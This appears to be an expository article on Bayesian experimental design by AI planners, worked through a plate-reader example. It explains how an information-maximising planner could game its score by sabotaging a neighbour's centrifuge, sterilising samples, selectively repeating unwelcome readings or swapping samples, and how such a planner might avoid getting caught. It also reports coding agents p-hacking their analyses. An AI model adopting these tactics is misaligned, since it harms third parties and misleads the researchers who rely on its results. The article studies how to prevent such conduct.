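# Preparation and manipulation in the planning of experiments by AI

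## Preparing an experiment and steering its data

Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics for choosing experiments before seeing their results. An experiment here is any source of data, such as a tube in a laboratory, a network of sensors or a run of an expensive computer simulation. The method uses a probabilistic model to predict what researchers would learn from each candidate experiment, then picks the best. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, credit the statistician Dennis Lindley with its information-based form, which dates from 1956, and note that the calculations were largely impractical until computers and algorithms improved.

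AI systems now plan some experiments, and in a few laboratories they run them too. A planner that scores a whole series of experiments, not just the next one, can often raise its score by acting on the world between measurements, for example by cleaning a lens or preparing a reagent. It may also raise its score in ways that the people who asked the question would never have agreed to.

### Campaigns, beliefs and bits

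A campaign is a planned series of experiments that serves one declared question. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the unknown quantity behind that question: the position of a leak, the strength of a drug, or a plain yes or no. Before the first experiment the lab holds a prior, p(θ), which gives a probability to each possible answer. The model supplies a likelihood, p(y | θ, d), the probability of seeing data y if θ has a given value and the lab uses design d. The design covers whatever the experimenter controls, such as where to put a sensor or when to take a reading. Once the data are in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

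p(θ | y, d) = p(y | θ, d) p(θ) / p(y | d)

The denominator is the probability of those data, averaged over all the answers the lab considers possible. In a campaign, the posterior after one experiment becomes the prior for the next.

To compare designs, the lab needs a number for how much each would teach. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Expected information gain (EIG) is the average fall in that uncertainty:

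EIG(d) = H(θ) − H(θ | y, d) = I(θ; y | d)

H(θ) is the uncertainty now, and H(θ | y, d) is the uncertainty that will remain on average after the data arrive. Their difference equals I(θ; y | d), the mutual information between θ and the data. An experiment scores well when different answers to the question would produce visibly different data. A single surprising result can leave a lab less sure than it was, but the average reduction in uncertainty is never negative, as Huan and colleagues point out, and it is zero only when the data are statistically independent of θ. For a yes-or-no question at even odds, a whole campaign can gain at most one bit.

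These formulas assume that knowing which experiment comes next, without its outcome, does not change belief about θ. Huan and Marzouk (2016) state this in a footnote to *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*. For example, pointing a telescope at a star tells us nothing about the star until the data come in. The algorithm that Huan and colleagues describe for simulating campaigns also assumes that θ stays constant, since it draws a value once at the start and holds it fixed to the end. Both assumptions are harmless when the only possible actions are placing sensors and reading them, but they look less safe when an action can affect the thing under study.

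The simplest way to plan a campaign is greedy selection, which means choosing the experiment expected to give the most information by itself, running it, updating, and repeating. Greedy methods are easy to program and require little computation, and according to *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021), they were still the most common approach. In a familiar puzzle, someone must use a pan balance to find the one ball in a set that differs in weight. A good rule of thumb is to choose the weighing whose possible outcomes are closest to equally likely. Such rules often work, but they can lead to a worse sequence than one planned as a whole.

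Campaign-level planning scores each step by its effect on the information gained over all the remaining experiments. Huan and Marzouk write this as a recursion in which a step's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best continuation from the resulting state. That state combines the belief state, which is the current posterior, with the physical state, which is everything else that affects later experiments. In a laboratory, the physical state is the condition of the instruments, samples and surroundings. Huan and colleagues give the example of a mobile sensor's position. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) gives the usual reason for scoring the cumulative total, which is that it lets the planner account for the long-term effects of each decision.

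Greedy selection counts only an action's immediate gain and ignores its effect on later experiments, so it gives no credit for improving the physical state. Calibrating an instrument produces no data about θ, so its greedy score is zero, and even a weakly informative measurement is chosen over it. A preparatory step is an action like this, which reveals little or nothing itself but lets later experiments reveal more.

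### A culture, a plate reader and two time slots

A lab receives a cell culture and must find out whether it was contaminated when it arrived. θ is therefore yes or no, and it describes the culture's state in the past. The lab's instrument is a plate reader, which shines light through small wells of liquid and measures how much gets through. The reader is noisy, and the lab has only two time slots before it must report. An AI planner decides how to use them and considers four alternatives to taking two readings.

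It could calibrate the reader by measuring a reference sample of known cloudiness. This gives no information about the culture, but it makes the next reading more precise. Calibrating uses up one reading of the culture, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how noisy the reader was beforehand.

The AI could switch off a neighbour's centrifuge, which adds noise by shaking the shared bench. In the model of the experiment, this may look exactly like calibration, with the same fall in noise and the same gain in information about θ. It scores even better than calibration if it uses no time slot. The model doesn't include the neighbour's samples, which are inside the centrifuge.

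A stranger option is to sterilise the culture, after which anyone can state with near certainty that nothing alive is growing in it. If the programmer carelessly encoded the question as "is the culture contaminated?", this removes almost all the uncertainty in one step, without a reading. But the lab asked about the culture as it arrived, and the treatment may have destroyed the evidence.

Finally, the planner could repeat readings selectively. Suppose the lab already thinks the culture is probably clean. A reading of "clean" makes everyone surer, while a reading of "contaminated" can leave them less sure than before. The planner therefore passes on every "clean" reading and replaces each "contaminated" one with a second attempt. The updater, meaning the person or system that draws conclusions from the data, treats whatever it receives as an ordinary reading. This raises the updater's average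 stated confidence, and with it any score that counts that confidence, but it also gives a contaminated culture a second chance to be read as clean.

The calibration is the only action most people would accept without asking anything further. The other actions are not always wrong. The neighbour might happily pause the centrifuge, and repeating every reading under a rule fixed beforehand is good practice. As a working definition, manipulation is a step that raises the information score in a way the people who set the question would reject. This definition leaves open which steps they would reject and why.

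AI systems already choose among analyses of the same data based on the results, a practice similar to selective repetition. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier coding agents (AI systems that write and run analysis code) simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a test fixed in advance. On real data about immigration and welfare support, one model settled on an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it explicitly tried to restrain its search.

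This effect can occur even when nobody asks for a particular answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents that received only a prior belief still tended to pick final analyses that agreed with it, and many of their reports passed a methodological review. The assistant in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) occasionally went along when users asked whether any seven-day period would show a significant effect or proposed dropping an inconvenient date. All of these agents chose among analyses of existing data, so the results are indirect evidence about a planner that controls an instrument, but they show how readily selection occurs when a striking result would satisfy the request.

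### Where the problem arose for AI

The warning most relevant to the plate reader comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes Scientist AI, a system intended to be safer because it would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One of its intended uses is research. The system holds a probability distribution over the theories that could explain the data so far, and a separate generator samples experiments, favouring those that would yield more information about which theory is right. Humans carry out or simulate the chosen experiments, then add the results to the data and repeat the cycle. The system also acts as a guardrail, screening out dangerous or unethical experiments that the generator proposes.

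In section 3.7.5 of the same paper, Bengio and colleagues consider an AI that designs real-world experiments to reduce uncertainty about a hypothesis, and warn that it might try to "tamper with the sources of information gain". They propose excluding such hacking from the experiment's scope, but do not say how to recognise it. This is difficult because calibration also interferes with a source of information gain, since somebody deliberately alters the instrument so that the data will come out differently. A rule against touching the sources would therefore forbid calibration, the one step in the example that everybody accepts.

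The paper also suggests that a good strategy for a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might be to make the world more predictable. Sterilising the culture does this for a single dish.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since developed the proposal into a formal safety argument. The argument covers only the predictor, and any agency is confined to separate, audited code around it. A program that plans campaigns and acts on a laboratory would presumably belong to that code, so which steps it may take remains an open question.

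The general worry appears earlier in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which recounts a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device with which an agent can rewrite its own observations before receiving them. An agent that maximises reward has good reason to use the box, since it can feed itself the highest reward forever. Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeking agent, which gets more utility from observations it thought improbable, would not consistently do so. This suggests that the pursuit of information works against one crude form of self-deception, but it doesn't protect the neighbour, because switching off the centrifuge yields genuine data.

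Laboratories that could face these choices now exist. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where an AI system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes Google's VERID, which connects AI agents to a robotic workbench. VERID keeps a continuously updated digital model of the bench's physical state, down to the reagent and liquid volume in each well. Every block of commands must pass a simulation before the robot executes it.

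That simulation checks for practical faults such as collisions, mismatched containers and attempts to draw up liquid from an empty well. A command to sterilise a sample could pass because it is feasible. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the project, also describes an example of good planning by the system. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the AI at first appeared to have found better molecules. Adding a control revealed that they did not recognise their target, and the next round improved. Researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot.

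### Two easy answers

Is there a principled criterion that separates preparation from manipulation when both raise expected information gain? There are two obvious ways to avoid looking for one.

A designer could forbid lookahead and let the planner choose only the next most informative measurement, but this would lose useful science. The lab with the noisy reader, for example, would never calibrate it unless a person stepped in. Huan and Marzouk simulated a search for the source of a drifting contaminant and found that their lookahead policy had advantages over both greedy selection and batch design, in which the lab fixes every experiment at the outset. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) treats both simpler methods as special cases of full sequential planning that are generally suboptimal. The common threshold rules for stopping discussed in *Optimal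 Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) are also shortsighted, because they ignore the value of further experiments. How much is lost by planning without lookahead will vary from one campaign to another. The ban would not make the planner safe either. Sterilising the culture brings an immediate gain under the carelessly worded question, so a greedy planner would choose it too.

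The opposite course is to allow every step that raises the score. Then the planner has as much reason to switch off the centrifuge as to calibrate the reader, and more if switching it off is quicker. A more capable planner makes this worse because it will find more harmful steps that raise the score, including ones that no human had thought to rule out. Having a person approve each action would help, but that person still needs grounds for approving the calibration and refusing to let the planner switch off the centrifuge.

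A preparatory step is easiest to assess by checking several things in order. The first is whether the step gains anything, since one that gains nothing needs no defence. The second is whether θ still means what it meant when the lab asked its question. The third is whether the step biases what the data lead the updater to believe, and the fourth is whether it hides or destroys information that someone could otherwise have had. Switching off the centrifuge may pass all four checks, so the last check is whose permission the planner needs before it changes part of the world to get better data.

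## Valuing a step that pays off only in later experiments

Calibrating the plate reader helps one time slot later, when the lab takes a more reliable reading. A planner deciding whether to calibrate has to work out what that later reading is worth with and without calibration, then count the difference as the value of calibrating. The standard method is dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions by starting from the last one.

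### Working backwards from the last experiment

Huan and Marzouk model a campaign of N experiments. Before each experiment, the lab has a belief state b and a physical state s. The planner picks a design d, and the lab observes data y. The lab then uses Bayes' rule to update b to a new belief b′, while the physics of the setup changes s to s′. Each experiment also has a reward g, which is often negative because it usually represents a cost in money or time. After the last experiment, a terminal reward reflects the value of the lab's final state.

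The planner needs both parts of the state. Two labs may have the same beliefs about the same culture, but if only one has a calibrated reader, their best next steps differ. According to Huan and colleagues, when the probability of new data depends on what happened earlier, the posterior alone is not enough for planning, and a physical state has to supply the missing information.

Let V_k(b, s) be the highest total reward the lab can expect from experiment k onwards. The Bellman equation links each stage to the next:

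V_k(b, s) = max over d of E[ g_k + V_{k+1}(b′, s′) ]

Here E is an average over the data that the current belief predicts. After the last experiment there is nothing left to choose, so V_N is the terminal reward. The planner works backward from V_N, finding the best final experiment for every state the lab might be in, then the best one before that, and so on to the first. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a design for each possible state.

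For a campaign whose purpose is to learn θ, Huan and Marzouk use as terminal reward the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prior to the final posterior:

D = Σ p(θ | all data) log₂ [ p(θ | all data) / p(θ) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers. D measures how far the campaign has moved the lab's beliefs, so it is never negative, even when surprising data leave the lab less certain than before. The campaign's expected information gain is the average of D over all the data the campaign might produce.

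The lab could instead score each experiment as it happens, using the divergence from the belief just before it to the belief just after. Shen and Huan proved in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* that terminal and incremental scoring give the same expected total under any policy. Huan and colleagues later gave a shorter proof from the chain rule of mutual information:

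I(θ; y₀, …, y_{N−1}) = I(θ; y₀) + I(θ; y₁ | y₀) + … + I(θ; y_{N−1} | y₀, …, y_{N−2})

The left side is the terminal score, and the terms on the right are the incremental scores. The equality holds on average, so the two totals can differ in any single run. It also requires the lab to update its beliefs with the same model that generates the data.

Changing when a planner awards the bits therefore doesn't change the value it gives to calibration. Under incremental scoring, the calibration gets none and the reading after it gets all of them, while under terminal scoring no step gets any until the end. Either way, the calibration gets credit only through the term V_{k+1}, which greedy selection drops. Greedy selection also needs incremental scoring, since it never reaches the terminal reward. For a planner that looks ahead, the choice is mostly about computing. Terminal scoring takes one divergence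 calculation per simulated campaign, but Huan and colleagues point out that the delayed reward can make it harder to learn the value of the intermediate states.

### What the calibration is worth

Suppose a step yields no data about θ, changes the physical state from s to s*, and costs c, converted into bits at whatever rate the lab trades information against time and money. The belief b stays the same. If the lab would otherwise have done nothing, the value of the step is:

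V_{k+1}(b, s*) − V_{k+1}(b, s) − c

That is how much the step adds to the value of everything that follows, minus its cost. Usually the lab could have taken a measurement instead, which makes the condition stricter. V_{k+1}(b, s*) − c must then exceed the value of what the measurement would reveal immediately plus the expected value of continuing with a better-informed belief and unimproved equipment.

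In the lab with two time slots, the prior probability that the culture arrived contaminated is 0.5. The reader misclassifies the culture with probability 0.30 before calibration and 0.05 afterwards, whether the culture was contaminated or clean. We assume for now that errors in separate readings are independent and that time slots are the only resource that matters.

At even odds, a reading with error probability e leaves an uncertainty of

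h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and so gains 1 − h(e) bits. For the uncalibrated reader h(0.30) is 0.881, and one reading gains 0.119 bits.

Two uncalibrated readings agree with probability 0.58. When they agree, the lab becomes about 84% sure of the verdict, with 0.623 bits of uncertainty left. When they disagree, they cancel out and the lab is back at even odds, with 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.781 bits, so the two readings together provide 0.219 bits of information.

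If the lab calibrates first and then reads once, h(0.05) is 0.286 and the gain is 0.714 bits. Calibrating first therefore gains 0.495 bits more than taking a reading first. Without calibration, the lab would need twelve readings to learn more than it does from a single calibrated one.

A greedy planner never discovers this. In the first slot, a reading is expected to yield 0.119 bits and calibration zero, so the planner takes a reading. In the second slot, another reading is expected to yield 0.100 bits and calibration still zero, so it takes another reading. It finishes with 0.219 bits, less than a third of what was available. More time slots wouldn't change its behaviour, because the expected yield of another noisy reading is always above zero.

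For a planner that looks ahead, the value of calibration depends heavily on how many slots remain:

| Time slots left | Read every time | Calibrate first, then read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.219 bits | 0.714 bits |
| 3 | 0.305 bits | 0.880 bits |

With one slot left, calibrating wastes it, so the greedy choice is correct. With three slots left, the order of steps also matters. A lab that reads, calibrates and then reads again gets 0.737 bits, less than it would have got by calibrating first.

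The value of calibration also depends on what the lab already believes. A lab that is already 99% sure has only 0.081 bits of uncertainty left, so no calibration can be worth more than that. The calibration also has to work reasonably well. In the two-slot case, it must bring the error below about 0.23 to be better than a second reading.

Assuming that errors are independent favors the uncalibrated reader. If its mistakes come from a fixed offset, the second reading will tend to repeat the first one's error, so two readings gain less than 0.219 bits and calibration has an even larger advantage.

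### Vehicles that move before there is much to measure

The clearest published example of a preparatory step comes from Shen and Huan, who simulated a vehicle looking for the source of a contaminant in a square area. The vehicle starts in the centre and takes two measurements. In their first case, the source is off during the first measurement, so that measurement gives no information about the source's location. The source switches on shortly afterwards, and the contaminant spreads evenly in all directions. The best places for the second measurement are the corners, but the vehicle can't reach a corner from the centre in one move.

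Since moving carries a penalty and there is nothing yet to detect, the greedy policy stays put. The lookahead policy moves towards a corner despite the penalty. In the run that Shen and Huan illustrate, the lookahead policy loses 0.040 at the first step, where the greedy policy loses nothing, but finishes with a total reward of 2.941 against 2.022. Over 10,000 simulated campaigns, the mean reward was 0.615 for lookahead and 0.552 for greedy selection, with standard errors of 0.007 and 0.005. The reward is the information gained, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), minus the movement penalty.

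Preparation is meant to raise the average score, and the head start doesn't help in every run. The lookahead policy had more low-scoring runs than the greedy one because the source sometimes turned out to be far from the corner the policy had headed for.

Huan and Marzouk's first case is similar but less pure. A vehicle moves along a line, with the contaminant probably to its left. The air is calm until the first measurement, after which a strong wind blows the plume to the right. Under the greedy policy, the vehicle goes left, toward the contaminant's likely position, and then has to follow the plume back to the right. Under the lookahead policy, it usually starts moving right immediately, so it is well placed when the plume arrives. Over 1,000 runs, the mean reward was 0.15 for the lookahead policy and 0.07 for the greedy policy, each with a standard error of 0.02.

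Some of that difference is travel cost rather than knowledge. The penalty in this simulation grows with the square of the distance moved, and Huan and Marzouk blame it for much of the greedy policy's poor score. The first measurement can also reveal something here, so moving right is partly a measurement and partly a preparation. (In another of their cases, an informative first measurement gives the vehicle access to a more precise sensor.)

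Shen and Huan's second case removes the movement penalty, so the scores measure only information gained. A wind towards the top right strengthens over time. The lookahead policy gained 1.344 nats on average and the greedy policy 1.178, a difference of about 0.24 bits. Batch design, which can't react to the first result, gained 1.264. It also sent the vehicle downwind at the start. This sort of preparation requires foresight but not feedback from earlier results. The same is true of the plate reader, since the lab could decide at the outset to calibrate it before taking readings.

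All of these results come from simulations in which the planner had the correct model of the wind and the sensor. They show how much lookahead can help when the planner correctly models how its preparations will work.

### From dual control to automated laboratories

Control engineers worked on a closely related problem decades earlier. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum began publishing on what he called dual control, in which a controller has to steer a system it does not fully understand. Each action moves the system and may also change how much later measurements reveal. A controller that always does what currently seems best for steering may never learn enough to steer well, so it can be worth disturbing the system a little to learn about it. In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse gave a precise account of this "dual effect" of an action on the system's future state and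 on future uncertainty about the system.

Calibration has a dual effect in this sense, since it changes the reader and so changes what the lab can learn. But the planner of an experimental campaign steers the equipment in order to learn, whereas in dual control learning is useful because it improves the steering.

Statisticians have also long planned around equipment that is hard to change. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) credits Peter Whittle with a 1965 treatment of sequential design that included the cost of switching between types of experiment. A more common approach is the split-plot design, which groups the runs into blocks and changes the hard-to-change setting only between blocks. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which presents software for computing such designs, gives an example with 21 runs, three a week, and one setting that stays fixed throughout each week. This saves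 the lab a lot of resetting, but the schedule is a batch design, so it doesn't take into account whether this week's results make next week's changeover worthwhile.

A full dynamic program would account for a step's value in later experiments, but it can rarely be solved exactly. The number of possible sequences of designs and results grows exponentially with the number of experiments, so researchers approximate. Shen and Huan trained a neural network to act as the policy. On a small test problem, training took 24 seconds, compared with 837 for Huan and Marzouk's method. The trained network then planned 10,000 two-experiment campaigns in 4 seconds, while the older method needed 24,396. *Step-DAD* (2025) starts from a similar policy, trained before the campaign to maximise total information over all the experiments, and refines it periodically as real data arrive. *Sequential Bayesian Optimal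 Experimental Design in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) extends this kind of planning to mobile sensors that must reconstruct the entire initial pattern of contamination around two buildings, with a single information reward at the end.

Shortcuts in planning can lose preparatory steps. In *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019) proposed computing the best batch for all the remaining experiments, running one experiment from it, and then replanning. One selection rule that worked well was to run the experiment with the highest immediate reward. In their problems no experiment changed the equipment, so the order mattered little. With the plate reader, the same rule would run the reading before the calibration, which would then be useless. Treating calibration and reading as one experiment would avoid this.

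Jiang and colleagues also warn that looking too far ahead can hurt in practice, because the model is always somewhat wrong. The risk is especially high for preparation, because a lab that calibrates its reader without improving it has gained nothing from the time slot it used, whereas even a disappointing measurement yields data.

Automated laboratories now face these choices regularly. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), whether one-step selection is adequate depends on the experiment's structure. When a single experiment is a sequence of steps, such as a multi-stage synthesis, the planner may need to look several steps ahead to allow for delayed effects and accumulating uncertainty. In chemical reactors, even reaching the desired settings can take planning, so *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes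 the permitted moves between settings in the optimisation.

*Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) comes closest to valuing preparation in a laboratory. A solar cell, for instance, is built up in layers, and nobody can measure its efficiency until it is finished. The paper's planner keeps an inventory of part-processed samples and can resume work on any of them. It scores each early stage by the expected score of the next, working back from the final measurement as in the Bellman equation. Across a wide range of simulated tasks, it found better solutions faster than a standard optimiser that uses only the final result. The goal is to find the best product rather than to answer a fixed question. The early stages also usually return some data of their own, so much of the benefit comes from measuring sooner.

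A planner can also keep track of its physical state without planning to improve it. In *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices*, Langerak, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an optimiser a record of the parts a designer had already made, so that it could take into account which new prototypes would be cheap. In simulations it reached similar performance for about 70% of the cost, and a study with 12 people designing joysticks found similar savings. But the optimiser chooses the prototype with the most expected improvement per unit of cost at the current step. It therefore makes use of existing parts, but doesn't count the future benefit of making a part that five later prototypes could share.

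In many real laboratories, people still do the preparation. The AI agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) submitted and ordered the measurements, analysed the results and flagged failed liquid transfers, but humans designed and prepared the plate of reactions and approved the limits of the campaign. The plan is for the agent to choose which condition to prepare next, and for an operator or approved automation to prepare it. The agent would then choose preparations as well as measurements, so it would matter whether its score counted a preparation's benefit to later experiments.

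### Equal distributions get equal scores

The dynamic program solves the problem of undervalued preparation. It does nothing to distinguish acceptable preparation from the other kind.

Once the lab has calibrated its reader, the joint distribution of θ and the next reading is:

| | Reading says "contaminated" | Reading says "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Culture arrived contaminated | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Culture arrived clean | 0.025 | 0.475 |

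These four probabilities are enough to calculate the expected information gain of 0.714 bits. Suppose instead that the reader was working properly all along and the noise came from the neighbour's centrifuge. Switching the centrifuge off takes one time slot and also cuts the error from 0.30 to 0.05. The four probabilities are the same, so the expected gain is again 0.714 bits. If switching it off takes no time, the lab has time for two good readings and the expected gain rises to 0.880 bits.

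Expected information gain depends only on the joint distribution of θ and the data, so two steps that lead to the same joint distribution must have the same expected information gain. The same is true of any other score that depends only on that distribution. A designer who instead used the probability of a correct final verdict would get 0.95 for both steps. The two steps would also score equally on the remaining variance or the expected quality of a medical decision based on the result.

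Looking further ahead doesn't distinguish the two steps either if they lead to the same probabilities for all later data, whatever experiments the lab chooses. The terminal rewards are then the same for any given set of results, so the best last experiment has the same value after either step. We can repeat this argument for each earlier experiment, working backwards, to show that the two steps have equal value.

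A more detailed model would not necessarily fix this. The lab could add the neighbour's samples to the physical state, so that the planner would correctly predict their ruin. But the Bellman equation uses the physical state only to predict what happens next and to calculate rewards. If the samples affect neither the lab's later data nor any reward, the planner can predict their loss perfectly and still assign no value to preserving them.

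Adding a penalty to the rewards g_k for spoiling someone else's work does distinguish the two steps. But that penalty isn't a function of the joint distribution, so somebody first has to decide that the neighbour's samples count, and how much. Penalizing only the use of the lab's own time and money could make matters worse, because flipping a switch takes less of both than running a calibration.

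The argument assumes that θ is the same quantity, with the same prior, after both steps. If a step changes what the question refers to, the two scores may not measure the same thing. The argument also assumes that the updater knows what was done and interprets the data with the correct likelihood. Otherwise the updater's stated confidence can differ from what the data support, as it does when a planner repeats unwelcome readings without telling the updater.

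"All later data" must also include the readings that a step prevents. Switching off the centrifuge might anger a neighbour into locking the shared room, and a planner with a long enough horizon would lower that step's score to account for the readings it could no longer take. But the penalty would disappear if the neighbour never found out who did it, so it gives the planner a reason to avoid getting caught rather than to leave the centrifuge on.

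Finally, two real interventions will rarely produce exactly the same distribution. This does little to solve the problem, because the small remaining differences are in precision and don't depend on whether anyone permitted the step. If switching off the centrifuge reduced the error to 0.04 instead of 0.05, it would score 0.758 bits and the planner would prefer it. If it reduced the error only to 0.06, the planner would prefer calibration, but for a reason unrelated to the neighbour. A criterion that reliably separates the two steps must use something other than what the data will show about θ, such as how the improvement comes about, what else the step changes, or who agreed to it.

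## Checking that a step leaves the question unchanged

The first test of a proposed step is whether it causally affects θ, the culture's state on arrival. If a step can alter the answer, a higher score may mean only that the planner has made the answer easier to know. Calibrating the reader and switching off the centrifuge both pass this test because neither changes θ.

### What design theory assumes, and a stronger condition

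Standard design theory assumes that this problem doesn't arise. In symbols, the assumption in Huan and Marzouk's footnote is

p(θ | d, I) = p(θ | I)

where I is the record of all earlier designs and results. Shen and Huan call it reasonable in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, and it is still standard: Cheng, Huan and Pan (2026), in *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest*, also take the prior to be independent of the design. But the assumption is only about belief, and a step can leave belief about the answer where it was while changing the answer.

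Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, published in 1995, supply a condition about causes. They start from Leonard Savage's account of decisions, in which a person chooses an act, the world is in some state that the person can't choose, and the act and the state together determine what happens. Let θ[S, D] be the value of θ if the world is in state S and the person chooses act D. Then θ is unresponsive to the decision if

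θ[S, D₁] = θ[S, D₂] for every possible state S and every pair of acts D₁ and D₂

To apply this, hold the world fixed, imagine choosing differently, and see whether θ comes out differently. A single possible state in which it does makes θ responsive. For the decision whether to sterilise the culture, there are two states to check:

| State of the world | Present state if left alone | Present state if sterilised | State on arrival, either way |
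|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Contaminated |
| Arrived clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |

The first row makes the culture's present state responsive to the decision. Its state on arrival is unresponsive.

Heckerman and Shachter prove that a variable unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it, so the causal condition implies the one in the design papers. But a variable can be independent of a decision and still respond to it. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin, and the person tossing it doesn't know the bet. The chance of winning is one half for either bet, so winning is independent of the bet. Winning still responds to the bet, because on any given toss, changing the bet changes whether it wins.

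A planner could exploit that gap. Suppose the lab gives a culture a 10% chance of being contaminated, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The planner replaces the culture with another, using a random number to give the new one a 10% chance of being contaminated. The probability that "the culture in the tube" is contaminated is still 10%, as the design papers require. But the planner kept the random number, so it can state the answer with certainty and collect all 0.469 bits without taking a reading. The causal condition rules this out, because if the original culture was contaminated, its replacement would usually be clean.

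Calibration passes the test. Switching off the centrifuge and repeating unwelcome readings also pass, since neither changes how the culture arrived. The lab will need other tests to find whatever is wrong with those steps.

### Making the answer certain, or making it a toss-up

If the question is carelessly worded to be about the culture's present state, and the odds are even, sterilising the culture removes the whole 1 bit of uncertainty, while a calibrated reading removes 0.714 bits. But sterilising reveals nothing about the state the culture was in when it arrived.

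A planner can also do the opposite and make the answer harder to guess. In the earlier example, the culture has a 10% chance of contamination, and a reading with error 0.05 gains only 0.298 bits because the lab was already fairly sure of the result. Suppose the planner tosses a fair coin without looking at it, and a machine contaminates the culture on heads and sterilises it on tails. The odds are now even, and the same reading gains 0.714 bits, but all of that information is about a state the planner created. The lab also ends up less sure what is in the tube, with an average of 0.286 bits of uncertainty left instead of 0.171.

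An easy check is to compare the planned information gain with the lab's initial uncertainty. Information about a fixed θ can't exceed that uncertainty, which was 0.469 bits, so a planned gain of 0.714 bits means the question has changed. Sterilising isn't caught by this check, because its planned gain is exactly the one bit that was available.

Which trick pays depends on how the planner counts. The earlier proof that terminal and incremental scoring give the same expected total relies on a single θ throughout the campaign. Once a step changes θ, the totals come apart:

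| What the planner counts | Even odds: read | Even odds: sterilise | 10% prior: read | 10% prior: toss, then read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in uncertainty about the current state | 0.714 | 1.000 | 0.298 | 0.183 |
| Information in the readings about the current state | 0.714 | 0 | 0.298 | 0.714 |
| Divergence of the final belief from the original prior | 0.714 | 1.000 | 0.298 | 1.451 |
| Information about the state on arrival | 0.714 | 0 | 0.298 | 0 |

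Counting the fall in uncertainty favours sterilising but not the coin toss. Counting the information in the readings favours the coin toss instead, because a reading of a culture known to be sterile is uninformative. The divergence, which Huan and Marzouk use as their terminal reward, rewards both if θ means the current state. It credits the coin toss with 1.451 bits on a yes-or-no question. Only the measure in the last row gives no credit to either trick, and it needs no penalty or list of forbidden actions.

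### Giving the question a date and a population

The wording of θ changed in the last row. Heckerman and Shachter make the same change in a footnote to Savage's example, in which a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be bad. The number of eggs in the omelette after the cook acts is responsive to the decision, while the number before the cook acts is a different, unresponsive variable.

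For the lab, this means defining θ at a moment before the planner's first action, as in "Was the culture contaminated when the courier handed it over on Monday?" The wording works if someone with perfect instruments could have recorded the answer before the campaign began, and nothing the planner does could make that record wrong.

A question needs to specify which cultures it covers as well as a date. Suppose θ is the arrival state of "the next culture we test". A planner with purchasing rights could switch from a supplier with a 10% contamination rate to one with a 50% rate. The gain per reading would rise from 0.298 bits to 0.714 without anyone tampering with a culture, and every answer would be true of the culture as delivered. But the lab would be learning about cultures it never asked about. Naming the population, for example "the forty tubes delivered in March", removes this gain too.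 It also stops the planner from discarding tubes that are hard to classify and counting only the rest.

The date and the population must be set before the campaign, because a planner that can set them later can choose whichever version of the question its actions have made easiest to answer. Setting them early doesn't protect the evidence, which sterilising the culture may still destroy.

### Planners that are scored on the present state

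Careful programmers can also make the mistake of scoring the present state. A robot that has to dock, for example, needs to know where it is now much more than where it was an hour ago. Engineers often describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which an agent acts on a world it can see only in part and keeps a probability for each state the world might currently be in. A variant called the ρ-POMDP, used in *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning* (2025), adds rewards that depend on those probabilities and favour actions that lower their entropy. The agent can earn these rewards by looking more carefully, but also by making the world simpler.

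In *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025), the uncertain quantity is whether the system will finish in a particular kind of state, such as one where its task is complete. If the best available policy succeeds half the time, an agent that also gathers information can tell better on each run whether it succeeded. But the agent's actions also help determine the outcome, so making failure certain would earn as high an information score as confirming a success. Only a separate reward for completing the task counts against failing on purpose.

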